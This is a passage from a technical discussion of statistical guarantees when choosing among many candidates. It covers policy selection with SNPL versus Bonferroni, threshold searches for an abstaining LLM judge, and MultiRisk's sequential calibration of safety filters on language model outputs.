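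Cho and colleagues' synthetic experiment, which had 1,000 observations and larger differences between policies relative to the noise, is consistent with this explanation. With 2,500 policies, SNPL approved a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for Bonferroni and 51% for a split that used a quarter of the data to choose. With 500 policies, the rates were 19% for SNPL and 63% for Bonferroni. Cho and colleagues reply that they designed SNPL for weak signals and large policy classes. But a nearly random choice of a few policies would also do badly whenever good policies are rare.

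A better option than a random draw was for the company to choose a policy using the data from which it had constructed the candidates. It couldn't certify the policy with those data, but it could then have tested the chosen policy on all 13,000 remaining observations at the full δ. The baseline methods in the experiment had to choose using those 13,000 observations.

### Threshold searches for language models

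Developers of language models face the same problem when they tune safety filters or automatic graders. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use a language model to judge whether answers to factual questions are correct. The system accepts the judge's verdict if the uncertainty is below a first threshold. Otherwise the judge searches the web and tries again, and the system accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold. If not, the system abstains. The aim is to ensure with 95% confidence that at most a chosen share of the accepted verdicts are wrong.

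To set the thresholds, Badshah and colleagues try every pair of uncertainty values found among 1,000 calibration questions, up to a million pairs. They compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate for each pair, discard the pairs whose bound exceeds the limit, and choose the remaining pair that accepts the most verdicts. Their theorem covers any pair fixed in advance, but not a pair chosen by this search, so they also report a conservative version that divides δ by the number of pairs.

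Suppose the limit is 20% wrong verdicts and a pair accepts all 1,000 calibration questions. Without the correction, the pair passes if at most about 18% of the verdicts are wrong. With δ = 0.05 divided by a million, it passes only if at most about 13.5% are wrong. On one benchmark of trivia questions, an 8-billion-parameter judge made about 16% errors when the system accepted every verdict. That error rate passes without the correction, but with it the system would have to abstain on some questions. The loss of coverage would be modest, because the same judge made 14% errors when the system accepted 91% of its verdicts. Searching a million candidates is practical here because each calibration question is a single record with a right or wrong verdict, and no importance weights inflate the variance.

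The uncorrected search kept the average error rate at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of answering model, judge and benchmark. The threshold pairs overlap heavily, so the search has far fewer than a million independent chances of error. But the guarantee concerns individual calibration sets, and an average over 100 splits can stay below the limit even if many splits exceed it. The average results therefore can't show that the correction is unnecessary.

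#### Setting one threshold after another

When the candidates have enough structure, the user can avoid a grid search. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of filters on a language model's answers, such as one for violent content followed by one for privacy violations. The first filter whose score exceeds its threshold determines the intervention, such as a refusal. Each filter has a limit on the average cost of the interventions it causes.

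Raising a filter's threshold makes it intervene less, so its own cost can only fall. The user therefore sets the first threshold at the lowest value that meets the first limit, then does the same for the second filter with the first one fixed, and so on. To allow for the next, unseen answer, the method adds one imaginary worst case to the n calibration cases. It requires

(sum of the n observed costs + largest possible cost) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

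For the later filters, it also uses slightly stricter limits when recalculating the earlier thresholds, because those thresholds depend on the same data.

Joshi and colleagues tested MultiRisk on a 7-billion-parameter model with two harmfulness scores and one uncertainty score, using 500 calibration cases and averaging over ten random splits. It met the limits on all three scores and gave more helpful results than *Learn then Test* with a Bonferroni correction over the threshold combinations. Pareto Testing wouldn't have helped, because every combination of thresholds lies on the Pareto front in this problem.

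Part of MultiRisk's advantage comes from a weaker guarantee: it limits each cost on average over possible calibration sets, whereas *Learn then Test* keeps the costs within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ. Joshi and colleagues prove that MultiRisk's average cost comes very close to the limit, so the thresholds chosen from a particular calibration set may produce a cost above the limit about half the time. This can be acceptable for a filter that a company recalibrates every week, since the errors average out, but they would not average out for a warehouse operator that approves one policy from one set of logs.
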